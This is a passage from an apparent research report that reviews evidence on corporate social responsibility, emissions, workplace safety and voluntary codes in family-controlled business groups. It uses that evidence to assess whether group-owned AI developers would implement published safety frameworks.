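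A possible explanation is that disclosure weakens a family's control but improves its reputation. A family with a moderate stake worries more about control, while one that owns nearly everything is unlikely to lose control and cares more about its reputation. *The role of family businesses and active family members in environmental performance* found a similar curve for carbon reporting, which was lowest at a family stake of 53.1%.

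Few affiliates of the largest Korean groups are likely to be on the rising side of the curve. The families' average direct holding of 3.5% is on the falling side, and even the 61.4% that all insiders hold together is almost exactly at the bottom.

But disclosure is a poor guide to what a firm does. Bothello and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured reporting and action separately, with 24 indicators of what companies report and 21 of what they do, such as using renewable energy and training employees. In a sample of 515 listed group firms in 35 countries between 2004 and 2016, they compared the company at the top of each group, which they call the apex firm, with the affiliates below it.

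Apex firms reported as much as their affiliates but did 4.5% less. One of the paper's examples is Lippo Karawaci, an Indonesian company whose 2015 annual report described health care it provided through a hospital subsidiary.

Apex firms that shared a name with their affiliates did about 2% less than those that did not, although the evidence is weaker. A shared name may make it easier for an apex firm to take credit for its affiliates' work. The size of the apex firm's stake in its affiliates made no clear difference.

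The comparison covers only group members, so it cannot show whether groups are more prone to symbolic adoption than stand-alone firms. The 4.5% difference is also modest, but it does show that firms can differ in effort even when their reporting is equal.

Family firms may also do more than they report. *Are Family Firms Greener* (Ginglinger, 2026) reviewed research on their environmental record. Studies that use companies' own disclosures tend to find that family firms do no better than other firms, or do worse, while studies that use measured outcomes, such as carbon emissions or green innovation, find that they do better. Ginglinger concludes that family firms promise less than other firms but deliver more.

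*Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) found much the same split among 3,832 firms in 35 countries. Family-controlled firms did no worse on carbon emissions than firms without a controlling owner, and in some settings they did better. But they did significantly worse on environmental scores built from qualitative information.

The same team's later results are less encouraging. In April 2026, *Controlled Firms Preferences and Carbon Emissions* reported that controlled firms with low environmental preferences emit 20% more carbon than widely held firms. The figure in the May 2026 draft is about 25%. Controlled firms with high environmental preferences emit about as much as widely held firms. A controlling owner therefore seems able to make a firm's record worse, but the study shows little sign that an owner who cares about the environment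 makes it better than a widely held firm's. Controlled firms did even worse where cutting emissions was expensive.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows what each comparison of affiliates with other firms measured.

| Study | Country | Measure | Affiliates compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi, Jo and colleagues | South Korea | Commercial ratings | Higher |
| Choi, Han and Kwon | South Korea | Civic group's index | Higher |
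| Lee | South Korea | Civic group's index | Lower |
| Lee, Shin and Lee | South Korea | Sustainability performance | Higher |
| Sahasranamam and colleagues | India | Donations and community spending | Higher |
| Ray and Ray Chaudhuri | India | Executives' survey answers | Higher |
| Guo and colleagues | China | CSR performance | Lower if also state-owned |
| Krammer and colleagues | 43 countries | Social performance | Higher |

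Part of the disagreement comes from combining different kinds of conduct in one score. KEJI gives 25 points for financial and managerial soundness, 20 for fairness, 15 each for social contribution, consumer protection and employee satisfaction, and only 10 for the environment. A group that gives generously but treats its suppliers badly could gain in one category and lose in another, so its total would depend on KEJI's weights.

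Much of the information also comes from the companies. Large groups have staff who write sustainability reports and answer questionnaires, so they can earn a better rating for the same conduct. Family firms that dislike publicity can earn a worse one. Ratings still have some value. *Corporate Social Responsibility, Corporate Governance and Earnings Quality* (Choi, Lee and Park, 2013) found that Korean firms with higher CSR ratings manipulated their reported earnings less, at least in some tests.

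Rating agencies also concentrate on large companies. Bothello and colleagues had adequate ownership data on 9,798 listed affiliates, but ASSET4 had CSR data on only 1,258 of them, or 13%. KEJI scores only 200 companies, and the Indian study left out firms with low sales. These results may describe Samsung Electronics or Reliance Industries reasonably well, but they are a weaker guide to a small, unlisted AI unit that no agency rates.

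Finally, two of the positive studies, one by Krammer and colleagues and one by Bothello and colleagues, share three authors and cover nearly the same years. The six positive results among the eight papers therefore come from fewer than six independent tests.

### Which findings apply to AI safety

Donations are the least relevant evidence. A company can build a school without changing its products, and the publicity often benefits the whole group. A safety framework may require the company to postpone a product that its sister companies are waiting for. The generosity of Indian groups suggests that Reliance could easily fund university research on AI safety or a public training programme, but it is almost no evidence of whether Reliance would hold back a model.

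The disclosure studies deserve the most weight in predicting whether developers will publish safety frameworks, and they suggest that family-controlled groups will be slow to publish detailed ones unless outsiders insist. The Korean signatories of the Seoul commitments fit this pattern so far. Naver, which has no classic controlling family, published a full framework, while Samsung covered only on-device AI. But two companies could easily differ for other reasons, and Naver's framework is thin. If Ginglinger is right that family firms deliver more than they promise, a missing framework is weak evidence that a developer does no safety work.

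The best guides to whether group firms would implement their commitments are the comparison of reporting with action and the studies of carbon emissions. Cutting emissions resembles holding back a model in that the firm bears the cost while other people get most of the benefit. Controlled firms performed worst where that cost was high, and delaying a commercially important model would be very expensive. Outsiders can estimate a factory's emissions even if its owner publishes nothing, but they have no comparable measure for the risk of an unreleased model, so an AI developer could fall short of its promises for longer before anyone noticed.

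The emissions studies also suggest that researchers should pay more attention to what owners want. Two families with identical stakes could run their AI affiliates very differently if only one worried about severe risks. The Lee, Koo or Ambani family's beliefs about those risks may therefore predict how it runs its AI affiliates better than the size of its stake does.

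## Does a shortage of cash weaken voluntary safety spending?

A shortage of cash probably weakens voluntary safety spending. When American companies got easier access to money, their workplace injuries and toxic emissions fell, and injuries rose at companies whose debts came due during the 2008 financial crisis. The closest study of business groups also supports this, but it uses a poor measure of financial pressure. Safety also costs more than the cash spent on it, because a developer that holds back a model loses revenue, and a rich parent does not make that loss any smaller.

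### Credit ratings in Korean groups

*Do Korean chaebols practice noblesse oblige?* (Joe, Lee and Oh, 2021) examined whether chaebol firms do more or less CSR when they are worried about their credit rating. It used 504 firm-year observations from 2005 to 2017 and scores from the civic group KEJI, which averaged 63.17 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 3.50.

A firm had a "credit rating concern" if its rating had a plus or minus, because a small change could move it to another letter grade. Earlier research suggested that rating agencies look favourably on CSR, so Joe and colleagues expected these firms to do more of it. Instead, firms with a rating concern scored 0.978 points lower on CSR, about 28% of a standard deviation, after adjusting for size, profit, debt and lasting differences between firms. Ratings were available for only 414 of the observations.

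The researchers also found less CSR where the control–ownership gap was wide. They had again expected more, since the public and the government might put more pressure on those firms. Each extra percentage point in the gap lowered the score by 0.025 points, so a firm with a gap 20 points wider would score half a point lower. This agrees with the other Korean studies of the gap, but it is only weakly significant after all the adjustments. The measure also overstates the gap, because it counts only the shares that families hold directly.

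A plus or minus on a credit rating is a poor measure of whether a firm needs cash. *The Likelihood of Credit Rating Changes and Corporate Financial Policies* explains that a plus marks a firm near an upgrade and a minus marks one near a downgrade, but Joe and colleagues put both in the same category. They also ignored the letter, so a firm rated AA− would count as worried and one rated BBB would not, even though the AA− firm can usually borrow more cheaply. Of the observations, 58% had a plus or minus, and it is unlikely that so many large Korean firms were short of money.

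The researchers also adjusted for cash holdings, dividends and investment to remove the effect of financial constraints, so they compared firms with similar amounts of cash. Cash holdings had no clear relationship with the CSR score. A better test would use firms that lose their investment-grade rating. *Do Firms Adjust Corporate Social Responsibility Engagement after a Focal Change* uses this threshold because it affects access to the public debt market.

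Another problem is that the index's soundness category includes a firm's ownership structure and investment capital. A firm with weak finances or a wide gap could lose points there without doing any less for its workers or the environment.

By contrast, *Do Credit Ratings Concerns Lead to Better Corporate Governance?* (2013) found that Korean firms with rating concerns improved their governance after the 1997 Asian financial crisis, mainly in chaebol groups, which had come to depend more on outside finance. Lenders can easily see a governance reform, and it may cost less than better working conditions or cleaner factories. If both studies are right, an AI affiliate worried about its lenders might set up a risk committee and publish its procedures while cutting its testing budget.

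### Injuries and pollution when access to money changes

It is hard to tell from ordinary financial data whether a lack of money causes harm, because badly run firms may have both poor finances and poor safety. Researchers have therefore looked for events that changed firms' access to money for reasons unrelated to safety.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used three such events and American injury records from 2002 to 2009:

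- In 2004 the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates fell by 8.7% at companies with foreign profits.
- Credit markets seized up from late 2007. Injury rates rose by 11.9% at companies that had a lot of debt to refinance in 2008.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. When oil companies had more cash, injury rates fell by 8.4% at their businesses outside oil production.

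These percentages describe the effect of a large change in yearly cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets. The actual changes were smaller. The tax holiday freed profits worth about 4% of assets, and the estimates imply that injuries fell by about 2.4%.

Each of the three tests has weaknesses. The companies with debt due in 2008 differed from those in the comparison group, and their injury rates followed a different trend before the crisis. The third test included only 19 oil companies. But the events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden factor is unlikely to explain all three results.

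The oil test is the most relevant to business groups because the money came from sister businesses in another industry. A profitable oil or chip business could likewise fund safety work at an AI affiliate, and a bad year for oil or chips could reduce that work.

Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety budgets are especially vulnerable to cuts because the spending is hard to justify when its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are rare. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies were worth 6.1% less when their injury rate was one standard deviation higher. A company short of money may therefore cut even safety spending that would have paid for itself. This could easily happen in AI, where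 the accidents that frontier frameworks try to prevent are even rarer and their costs are harder to estimate.

Pollution follows a similar pattern. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied toxic releases by American public companies, using the same tax holiday and two other changes that made money easier to get. Property that companies could pledge to lenders rose in value, and money flowing into mutual funds temporarily pushed up share prices, which made it cheaper to issue new shares. Toxic releases fell by 8% to 18%, with an average of about 14%.

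Companies that were short of money cut their spending on pollution control by 14%. Xu and Kim calculate that this saved the average company $7.14 million a year and cost society $428 million. The calculation is rough because it relies on an official estimate that the public loses $60 for every dollar companies cut.

The effect was stronger where regulators and other outsiders watched companies less closely. Companies with factories in several places moved pollution-control money to areas with strict air-quality rules and cut it elsewhere. An AI group could protect its testing budget for models it sells in Europe, where the law requires a safety framework, and cut it for models it sells only at home. Most voluntary AI commitments carry no penalty for breaking them, so they are more like pollution control in the loosely regulated areas, where companies cut the most.

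Two further studies support these results. *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) found lower toxic emissions after an American monetary policy change made it easier for some companies to raise money. *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) found the same after state laws improved access to debt.

Easier borrowing does not always increase safety spending, however. Bellon (2021) studied a law that reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up polluted property pledged as collateral. The law may have made loans easier to get, but firms then polluted more, invested less in pollution control and committed 17.54% more environmental violations. These effects were stronger for firms close to bankruptcy.

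Lenders can also make safety worse when they gain influence over a company. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries increased after companies broke the terms of their loans, because creditors then pressed them to cut costs. The source of the money therefore matters as well as the amount. A parent company whose name is on the AI product has more reason than a bank to care about accidents.

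### Cash costs and lost revenue

A safety framework involves two kinds of cost, and a shortage of cash affects them differently.

| Part of a safety framework | Kind of cost |
|---|---|
| Safety staff | Cash |
| Outside testers and auditors | Cash |
| Protection of model weights | Cash |
| Computing for tests | Cash if rented; lost revenue if it takes the developer's own chips away from customers |
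| Delaying or cancelling a model | Lost revenue |

A company with plenty of money can still neglect safety if time spent on safety reduces its revenue. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines between 1983 and 2015, using changes in the world prices of 16 metals, which individual mines could not influence. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, the mine had 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker, and inspectors found 0.13% more violations of safety rules. The mine was earning more, but it also gave up more revenue for each hour it spent on training or maintenance instead of production.

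Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of cash from the effect of lost output. Many mines belonged to companies whose other mines produced different metals. When the price of one of those metals rose, the company had more cash, but the mine's own output was no more valuable. Injuries at the mine fell by 0.021% for each 1% rise in that price. They fell within a few months, which suggests that some safety spending responds quickly to available cash.

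For each 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal, injuries rose by 0.164% at mines in larger companies and 0.074% at stand-alone mines. The proposed explanation is that higher prices give both kinds of mine the same incentive to produce more, but stand-alone mines are more likely to be short of cash, so the extra income lets them buy safety equipment that mines in larger companies can already afford. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it is a reason not to assume that a rich parent makes an affiliate careful.

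Returning to the earlier example of a framework that costs an AI firm $100 million, suppose that $20 million is for staff, testing and computing and $80 million is revenue lost to delay. If cash is so scarce that a dollar today is worth $1.50 to the firm (*k* = 0.5), the whole cost rises by half. If demand for the model doubles instead, only the cost of delay rises:

Normal year: 20 + 80 = 100

Cash shortage: 1.5 × (20 + 80) = 150

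Doubled demand: 20 + 2 × 80 = 180

A parent company with spare cash could bring the 150 back down to 100, but it could not reduce the 180. AI developers in rich groups may therefore be most reluctant to delay a model when their products are selling best.

### Money moving between affiliates

Groups often rescue their weaker members. Loans between affiliates are an important way of moving cash within Indian business groups, and they typically go to firms in financial difficulty. One reason is that a default hurts the rest of the group. After the first bankruptcy in an Indian group, the other members raised less money from outside, invested less, earned lower profits and became more likely to go bankrupt.

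A struggling AI affiliate therefore has a good chance of getting help from its group. But groups make such rescues to prevent a default, and cutting safety tests does not cause one. A parent might lend enough to pay the affiliate's creditors and finish its next model, but still let the safety team shrink.

The money for a rescue may come from an affiliate that is doing well. Gopalan, Nanda and Seru (2014), in *Internal Capital Market and Dividend Policies*, found in data from several countries that group firms paid higher dividends when their sister firms were making investments financed with new shares. In their model, the people who control the group take dividends from firms with spare cash and invest their share of those dividends in other affiliates.

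Dividends are an expensive way to move money out of a firm in which the group has a small stake. If a holding company owns 40% of an AI firm and wants $40 million for a sister firm, the AI firm has to pay a dividend of $100 million:

40% × 100 = 40

The other $60 million goes to outside shareholders. With a loan, the AI firm would need to lend only $40 million and would get it back if the sister firm recovered. An owner with a small stake therefore has good reason to prefer loans, which leave the AI firm's outside shareholders with much of the loss if the sister firm fails.

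Groups thus protect weak affiliates and take cash from strong ones. An AI affiliate might receive support for years while it builds its first models, then provide cash to the group once it makes a profit.

### Three cash situations of an AI affiliate

An affiliate with a rich parent company can keep its safety team through a bad year that would force a start-up to lay people off. This makes it easy to publish a framework and removes one obstacle to carrying it out, but the parent also has to want the safety work.

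An affiliate whose cash supports sister firms may have to cut spending even in a profitable year. It is likely to cut work that nobody misses at first, such as searching for unfamiliar risks or repeating tests after a model changes. It would leave its published safety framework unchanged, since withdrawing it would attract attention and save almost nothing. Delaying a release would also become harder to accept, because the sister firms would be waiting for the revenue too.

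An affiliate preparing to raise outside money has a reason to publish more. *Voluntary Non-Financial Disclosure and the Cost of Equity Capital* (Dhaliwal, Li and colleagues, 2010) found that companies were more likely to publish their first CSR report if raising equity had been expensive for them the year before. After publishing, those with better CSR records than their competitors could raise equity more cheaply. First-time reporters were also more likely than non-reporters to sell new shares in the following two years, and they raised more when they did. An AI affiliate could publish a safety framework for the same reason, even where listing rules did not require one.

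In that study, only the companies with better records got cheaper equity, so investors did not reward reports alone. Investors may find it harder to tell which AI developers have better records, because they have few ways to compare the risks of two developers' models. A framework with little information about actual testing could still reassure them.

The same share sale makes a long delay less attractive. Investors value a developer partly on its recent growth, so holding a model back for three months could lower the share price just when the affiliate needs the money.

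Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public in 2026 show both pressures. Its filing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to look for information about safety incidents, testing and governance, and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Investors who follow this advice would welcome a detailed safety framework but worry that acting on it could delay releases or reduce earnings.

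In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one reader's interpretation, and Anthropic was not short of cash. By his account, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. If investors' expectations can influence a company with that much cash, they could matter more to an AI affiliate that needs to sell shares to pay for its next model.

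## Voluntary codes in emerging-market firms and the role of regulators

For decades, companies in emerging markets have joined voluntary codes on pollution, product quality, corporate governance and social reporting. They usually joined because a customer, an investor or an official wanted them to, and they changed their conduct most where that party could check it. Based on this record, group-owned AI developers are likely to sign and publish safety commitments when their governments ask, but much less likely to carry them out unless someone can inspect their models and punish lapses.

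These codes rarely required a company to hold back its main product, so they were less demanding than an AI safety framework. Many of the studies measure reports, donations or share prices because companies' conduct is harder to observe.

### Certificates and the customers who check them

A factory's nearest equivalent to an AI developer's safety framework is a certified management system. The international standards ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for the environment, set no limits on defects or emissions. The company writes its own targets and procedures, and an outside auditor certifies that it has a working system. AI developers also choose their own thresholds, but most have no outside auditor.

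Many Chinese suppliers obtained these certificates because foreign buyers expected them. But certified firms in China then chose how closely to follow the standard based on how much their customers cared about it, how closely those customers monitored them, and what punishment the firms expected for falling short.

All of these firms had a certificate, so passing an audit did not guarantee full compliance. An auditor is paid by the firm, usually comes on an agreed date, and checks documents and a sample of the work. A customer who receives a bad batch, by contrast, can cancel the next order. Outside audits of AI developers, such as those G42 promises in its framework, may likewise have little effect if nobody who matters to the developer reads the results.

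Selling abroad seems to improve firms' conduct at home. Sahasranamam, Arya and Mukundhan (2022), in *Dual Institutional Embeddedness and Home Country CSR Engagement*, cite earlier research finding that Chinese firms that exported to developed countries improved their domestic environmental performance and obtained certificates. This may be partly because cleaner firms find it easier to win foreign customers.

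Jain (2013), in *The Public Role of the Private Sector*, found something similar among the 120 largest Indian companies. The study looked separately at companies' stated aims, their implementation and the results. Ownership and industry were related to what companies disclosed about their environmental aims, while family ownership and industry were related to environmental implementation. Neither ownership nor industry was related to social results, and only a company's links to the outside world made a difference there.

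These three levels are close to signing, publishing and implementing, although Jain took all the information from companies' own reports and websites. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a controlling family may influence what its affiliate writes about safety, while foreign customers and partners have more influence on what the affiliate does. That foreign influence would be weaker for a group that sells its AI only at home.

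### Pledges without inspections

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, is one of the best-known voluntary codes. Companies that join promise to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress every year. The UN removes companies that stop reporting, but it does not check whether their reports are true.

In a 2015 study of about 3,000 American companies, Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash found that members of the UN Global Compact did worse than non-members between 2000 and 2010 on the most costly and important parts of the pledge, such as human rights and the environment. Members improved only in more superficial ways. Berliner and Prakash blame the programme's weak monitoring and enforcement.

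The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to take part, but at first the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

A study published by Andrew King and Michael Lenox in 2000 compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies. Members tended to be dirtier to begin with, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. American factories had to report their toxic releases to the government and anyone could look up the figures, but this was not enough when nobody in the programme punished a poor record.

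Neither study proves that joining made companies worse, since companies with bad records have the most to gain from a better reputation and so may be quicker to join. But both studies show that large companies can join a code without complying with it, even in a rich country with strong courts and a free press. If Samsung or Reliance signed an AI pledge and changed nothing, that would not be unique to emerging markets or family groups.

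The Seoul commitments have much the same weaknesses as these two programmes. They also lack an equivalent of the Global Compact's reporting rule, since they contain no procedure for removing a signatory that never publishes a framework.

### India's code becomes a listing rule

India's voluntary code of corporate governance became compulsory within two years. Black and Khanna (2007) describe how this happened in *Can Corporate Governance Reforms Increase Firms’ Market Values*. Until 1991, the Indian state supplied most of the capital for private companies. It judged its lending agencies by how much they invested rather than what they earned, so managers had little reason to run their companies well for investors. After a fiscal crisis that year, the state cut back its financing and companies had to raise money elsewhere.

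In 1998 the Confederation of Indian Industry, an organisation of large companies, published a voluntary code of governance. Only a few major firms adopted it, and the general opinion was that a voluntary code would probably not persuade outsiders to invest.

The confederation then lobbied the securities regulator to make such rules compulsory. In May 1999 the regulator announced a committee to draft them, chaired by Kumar Mangalam Birla, an influential member of the confederation and the head of one of India's largest business groups. The committee published a draft in under five months, and in February 2000 the regulator adopted the rules as Clause 49 of the stock exchange listing agreement.

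Clause 49 requires companies to have an audit committee and a minimum number of independent directors. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify the accounts and internal controls. Large companies had to comply from March 2001 and medium-sized ones from 2002. The regulator postponed the main requirements for small companies until 2005 and exempted the very smallest.

Industry normally opposes such rules, as Black and Khanna point out, but large companies in India had something to gain from them. Investors could not easily tell which companies followed the voluntary code and which only said they did, so a compulsory rule made the promise more believable. When the regulator announced its plans, fast-growing companies, which were more likely to need new shareholders, and companies with shares listed abroad gained more than others.

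Because the rules were introduced gradually, Black and Khanna could estimate their value to investors by comparing large companies with small ones, which faced the same economic news but did not expect to comply so soon. Over two days around the announcement, the share prices of large companies rose by about 4% relative to those of small ones. After five days, the difference was 7%. Dharmapala and Khanna (2013), in *Corporate Governance, Enforcement, and Firm Value*, studied the longer-term effect and found that the rules, together with the heavier penalties that India introduced in 2004, raised the value of companies by at least 6%.

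These figures reflect investors' expectations, which may have been too optimistic. An independent director chosen by the controlling family may never oppose the family. The regulator could delist or fine companies that broke the rules, but its chairman said in November 2006 that it had not yet punished any. So even after the code became compulsory, the regulator was still relying on companies to comply voluntarily.

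India repeated the process with CSR, issuing voluntary guidelines in 2009, and in 2013 it passed the law on spending 2% of profits. An Indian group invited to join a voluntary AI code may therefore expect a law to follow and join early to influence its wording, as the confederation did with Clause 49.

Whether a business group would ask for a compulsory AI rule probably depends on who funds its AI affiliate and who buys from it. An affiliate that wants foreign investors or customers could benefit from a law that makes its safety promises credible. One that gets its money from the parent company and sells mainly to sister firms would bear the burden of complying with such a law but gain little from it.

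### Brazil's stricter market for new companies

Brazil improved its governance rules without forcing established companies to follow them. In December 2000 the São Paulo stock exchange opened the Novo Mercado, a separate market with stricter rules, and let existing companies choose whether to join.

The most important rule was that every share must carry a vote. Under the old law, up to two thirds of a Brazilian company's shares could be non-voting. An owner needed only half of the remaining third, plus one share, for full control:

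1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 17% of all shares

On the Novo Mercado, the same majority required just over 50% of the shares. A family with 17% would have had to buy many more shares or give up its guaranteed control, which helps explain why established family companies stayed out.

Ronald Gilson, Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler called this arrangement "regulatory dualism" in a 2011 article. Families with the political power to block a reform had less reason to fight one that did not bind them. Very few companies joined the Novo Mercado in its first years. From 2004, many chose it when they went public, since they needed outside investors and had no old privileges to lose.

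Joining was voluntary, but the rules were binding on companies that joined. Each company signed a contract with the exchange, and its shareholders could take disputes to arbitration. Conduct also changed in at least one respect, because anyone could check whether all of a company's shares had votes. In 2010, however, members rejected several proposals for stricter rules, including compulsory audit committees.

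A similar scheme for AI could offer a trusted label to developers that accept binding audits. New developers might join to win business from foreign banks or hospitals. Established groups would have much less reason to join, because they already have famous names, their own capital and sister companies as customers.

Dualism also suits AI less well than share markets. Someone who buys shares in a badly governed Brazilian company takes most of the risk and can demand a lower price. A dangerous model released by a developer outside the scheme may harm people who never bought anything from that developer. A strict tier without the largest domestic groups could therefore leave much of the danger in place.

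### Chinese companies that report for the government

In many emerging markets, the government matters more to a large company than its investors do. Regulatory dependence means a company's income or survival relies on licences, contracts, subsidies or permissions that officials can withhold. Research on corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports in China gives the clearest evidence of how this dependence affects voluntary commitments.

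Marquis and Qian (2014), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, studied listed companies' responses to government signals about how they should behave, using data on about 1,600 companies from 2006 to 2009. They examined whether a company published a social responsibility report separately from whether real activity lay behind it. Publishing depended on how a company relied on the government. For example, companies whose executives sat on political councils were more likely to report. The substance of a report depended more on the risk that officials would check it, and companies the government was likely to monitor were less inclined to publish a report with little behind it.

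The Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges issued guidelines on corporate social responsibility (CSR) disclosure in December 2007, each for certain categories of company. The number of CSR reports jumped in 2008. The exchanges set no compulsory standards or penalties, and the quality of the reports varied widely. Some companies covered by the guidelines published nothing, while some that were not covered published reports anyway.

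AsiaGlobal Online's *The Politics of Corporate Social Responsibility in China* (2018), which summarises research by Luo, Wang and Zhang, attributes much of this variation to politics. Companies with strong ties to the central government, including state-owned companies and those whose top executives were delegates to national political bodies, tended to report quickly and carefully. They depended on Beijing for resources and privileges, and some were also trained to write the reports by the agency that supervises state-owned companies.

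Many provincial governments had different priorities, because China's central government had long judged and promoted local officials largely by economic growth. Some provinces protected their largest polluters to meet growth targets. Provincial governments also allocated land, issued permits and collected taxes, so a local company could not safely ignore them.

Companies with ties to Beijing in a province that put growth first had to satisfy both the central and provincial governments. They published their reports within two years of the national guidelines, but the reports were very poor. Reporting promptly satisfied the central government without taking much time or money away from growth, because the companies put so little into the reports. Guangdong's leaders, by contrast, made sustainable development one of the criteria for judging officials and repeatedly urged companies to treat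 workers better. The national guidelines were the same in every province, so local officials' priorities seem to have made a large difference.

### Safety or speed

Dependence on the government makes a company do what officials ask for and can check. In AI that may be safety or speed, so dependence does not necessarily make the company more responsible. Ministers can easily see whether a national champion has launched its model on time and how it ranks against foreign models, but it is much harder for them to see whether the developer tested the model properly for severe risks.

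The simple model of a group owner's decision shows how much pressure for speed can matter. In its starting case, the owner has 20% of the cash-flow rights in the AI firm and 35% in the sister companies, and gains $23.5 million by implementing a safety framework. Suppose officials also want a national AI model by a certain date. If safety tests delay it, they withhold contracts worth $60 million from the sister companies. The owner's gain from implementing the framework, in millions of dollars, is now:

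0.20 × (60 − 100) + 0.35 × (90 − 60) = −8 + 10.5 = 2.5

A symbolic framework delays nothing, so the owner still gains 41.5 if nobody notices and loses 2 if somebody does. Before officials added their deadline, implementing the framework was the better choice once the chance of detection exceeded about 41%. With the deadline, the owner is indifferent when:

41.5 − 43.5p = 2.5, so p ≈ 0.90

Officials would have to catch about nine out of ten symbolic frameworks to make implementation worthwhile. Officials who want both safety and speed therefore need much better inspections than those who want only safety. They could instead stop penalizing delays caused by safety tests, which would probably be cheaper.

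Departments of the same government may also send conflicting signals, as Beijing and the provinces did. A science ministry may invite a group to sign a safety pledge while an industry ministry pays it to catch up with American developers. The Chinese evidence suggests that the group would then publish a framework quickly but with little substance.

### Korean groups and their government

South Korea's government has encouraged responsible business conduct among the chaebol since the 1997 Asian financial crisis. The literature review in Dessì and Kim's *Corporate governance and corporate social responsibility in chaebols* describes a long series of measures. The government founded an anti-corruption body in 2002. A governance institute, which publishes a voluntary code of best practice, began work with official approval the same year. From 2003 the commerce ministry promoted ethical conduct,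 and in 2006 it helped introduce indicators for sustainability reports, with annual awards for the best performers. The governance institute added environmental and social ratings in 2011.

Large groups could respond to most of these measures by publishing reports, setting up committees and paying for good causes. Samsung, Hyundai, LG and SK all publish sustainability reports and run social programmes. But Dessì and Kim conclude that Korean companies often treat CSR as separate from their main business.

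The groups reacted differently when the government interfered with that business. In 2010 the government set up a committee to improve relations between large and small companies. When the committee tried to reserve some industries for smaller firms, the groups resisted strongly, and its first chairman resigned.

For a chaebol, delaying an AI model would be more like giving up a market than publishing a report. The Korean record therefore suggests that groups will cooperate with officials on safety frameworks, institutes and training, but resist official attempts to stop a release. This evidence is limited because it comes from one committee, whose purpose was to help the groups' smaller competitors and suppliers. A group might object less to a safety rule that also applied to its rivals.

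Dessì and Kim also note that large donations have often followed the conviction of a group's owner for embezzlement or tax evasion. Many Koreans see such gifts as an attempt to repair the group's image. An owner in legal trouble could use an AI safety pledge in the same way, since it would please officials and require little of the group. It therefore helps to check what else was happening to a group when it signed.

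### Foreign rules and India's spending law

A company that operates abroad also depends on foreign governments and customers. Sahasranamam, Arya and Mukundhan tested whether this affects how Indian multinationals behave at home. They used 2,771 firm-year observations from 2008 to 2017 and measured donations and community spending as a share of sales. Companies that had invested more abroad gave more at home. The study uses logarithms of both measures, so its coefficient of 0.08 means that a company with twice as much foreign investment gave roughly 6% more:

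2^0.08 ≈ 1.06

The relationship was stronger for companies with more wholly owned subsidiaries in countries that an international index rated more demanding than India on responsible business. However, the average rating of the countries where a company had invested made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that companies respond when they have committed resources to a strict country, and that exposure to its standards alone is not enough.

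This suggests that having a few European users will not change an AI developer's behavior much. But a group with a large subsidiary in Europe has assets that a regulator there can reach and a local reputation that a scandal at home could damage. Even then, the study shows only that such companies donated more money.

Sahasranamam and colleagues also looked at the 2013 law, which applies to companies with a net worth above 5 billion rupees, sales above 10 billion or a net profit above 50 million. These companies gave more after the law took effect in 2014, as it required. The link between foreign investment and giving at home was also stronger for these companies. The proposed explanation is that multinationals can use compliance with the law to improve their reputation abroad, and that they need their government's help to expand.

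That help includes information, finance and investment insurance, so an Indian group that expands abroad still depends on officials at home, and may even depend on them more for a time. If foreign customers and Indian officials both asked for a safety framework, the pressures would reinforce each other. If officials instead asked for speed, the group would face the same problem as the Chinese companies with conflicting demands from Beijing and their provinces.

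Compliance with the spending law is easy to measure because an accountant can compare a company's spending with 2% of its profits. There is no similar figure for judging whether a developer has tested a model enough, and requiring developers to spend a certain share of revenue on safety would encourage them to relabel other costs as safety spending.

### Who would audit a model?

Chinese suppliers took certification more seriously when foreign buyers checked their work. It is less clear who would check an AI developer's work. The table lists the main candidates.

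| Possible checker | What it can examine | Its power over the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign business customers | The model's answers in normal use | They can stop buying | Few can test for severe risks |
| Sister companies | Possibly internal records | They can complain to the owner | They may want the model sooner |
| Auditors the developer hires | Whatever the developer shows them | They can refuse to approve | They depend on the developer for fees |
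| The home government | Internal records, if it demands them | Licences, contracts and subsidies | It may want speed, or own the developer |
| Independent researchers | Public services and released weights | Bad publicity | They usually test after release |

Foreign business customers are the closest equivalent to the buyers who audited factories. They would readily notice if a model gave wrong answers or leaked their data, because they would suffer the damage. But the dangers that frontier frameworks address, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, would mostly harm other people. A bank that uses the model to answer customers' questions has little reason to look for these dangers and probably lacks the staff to do it.

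Large buyers could still require a developer to show them the results of outside tests. Clothing brands sometimes inspected suppliers because campaigners and journalists blamed them for bad conditions there, even though those conditions mainly hurt the suppliers' workers. AI customers might similarly demand test results if the public held them responsible for the models they use, but so far a phone company or bank can choose a model without much risk of such blame.

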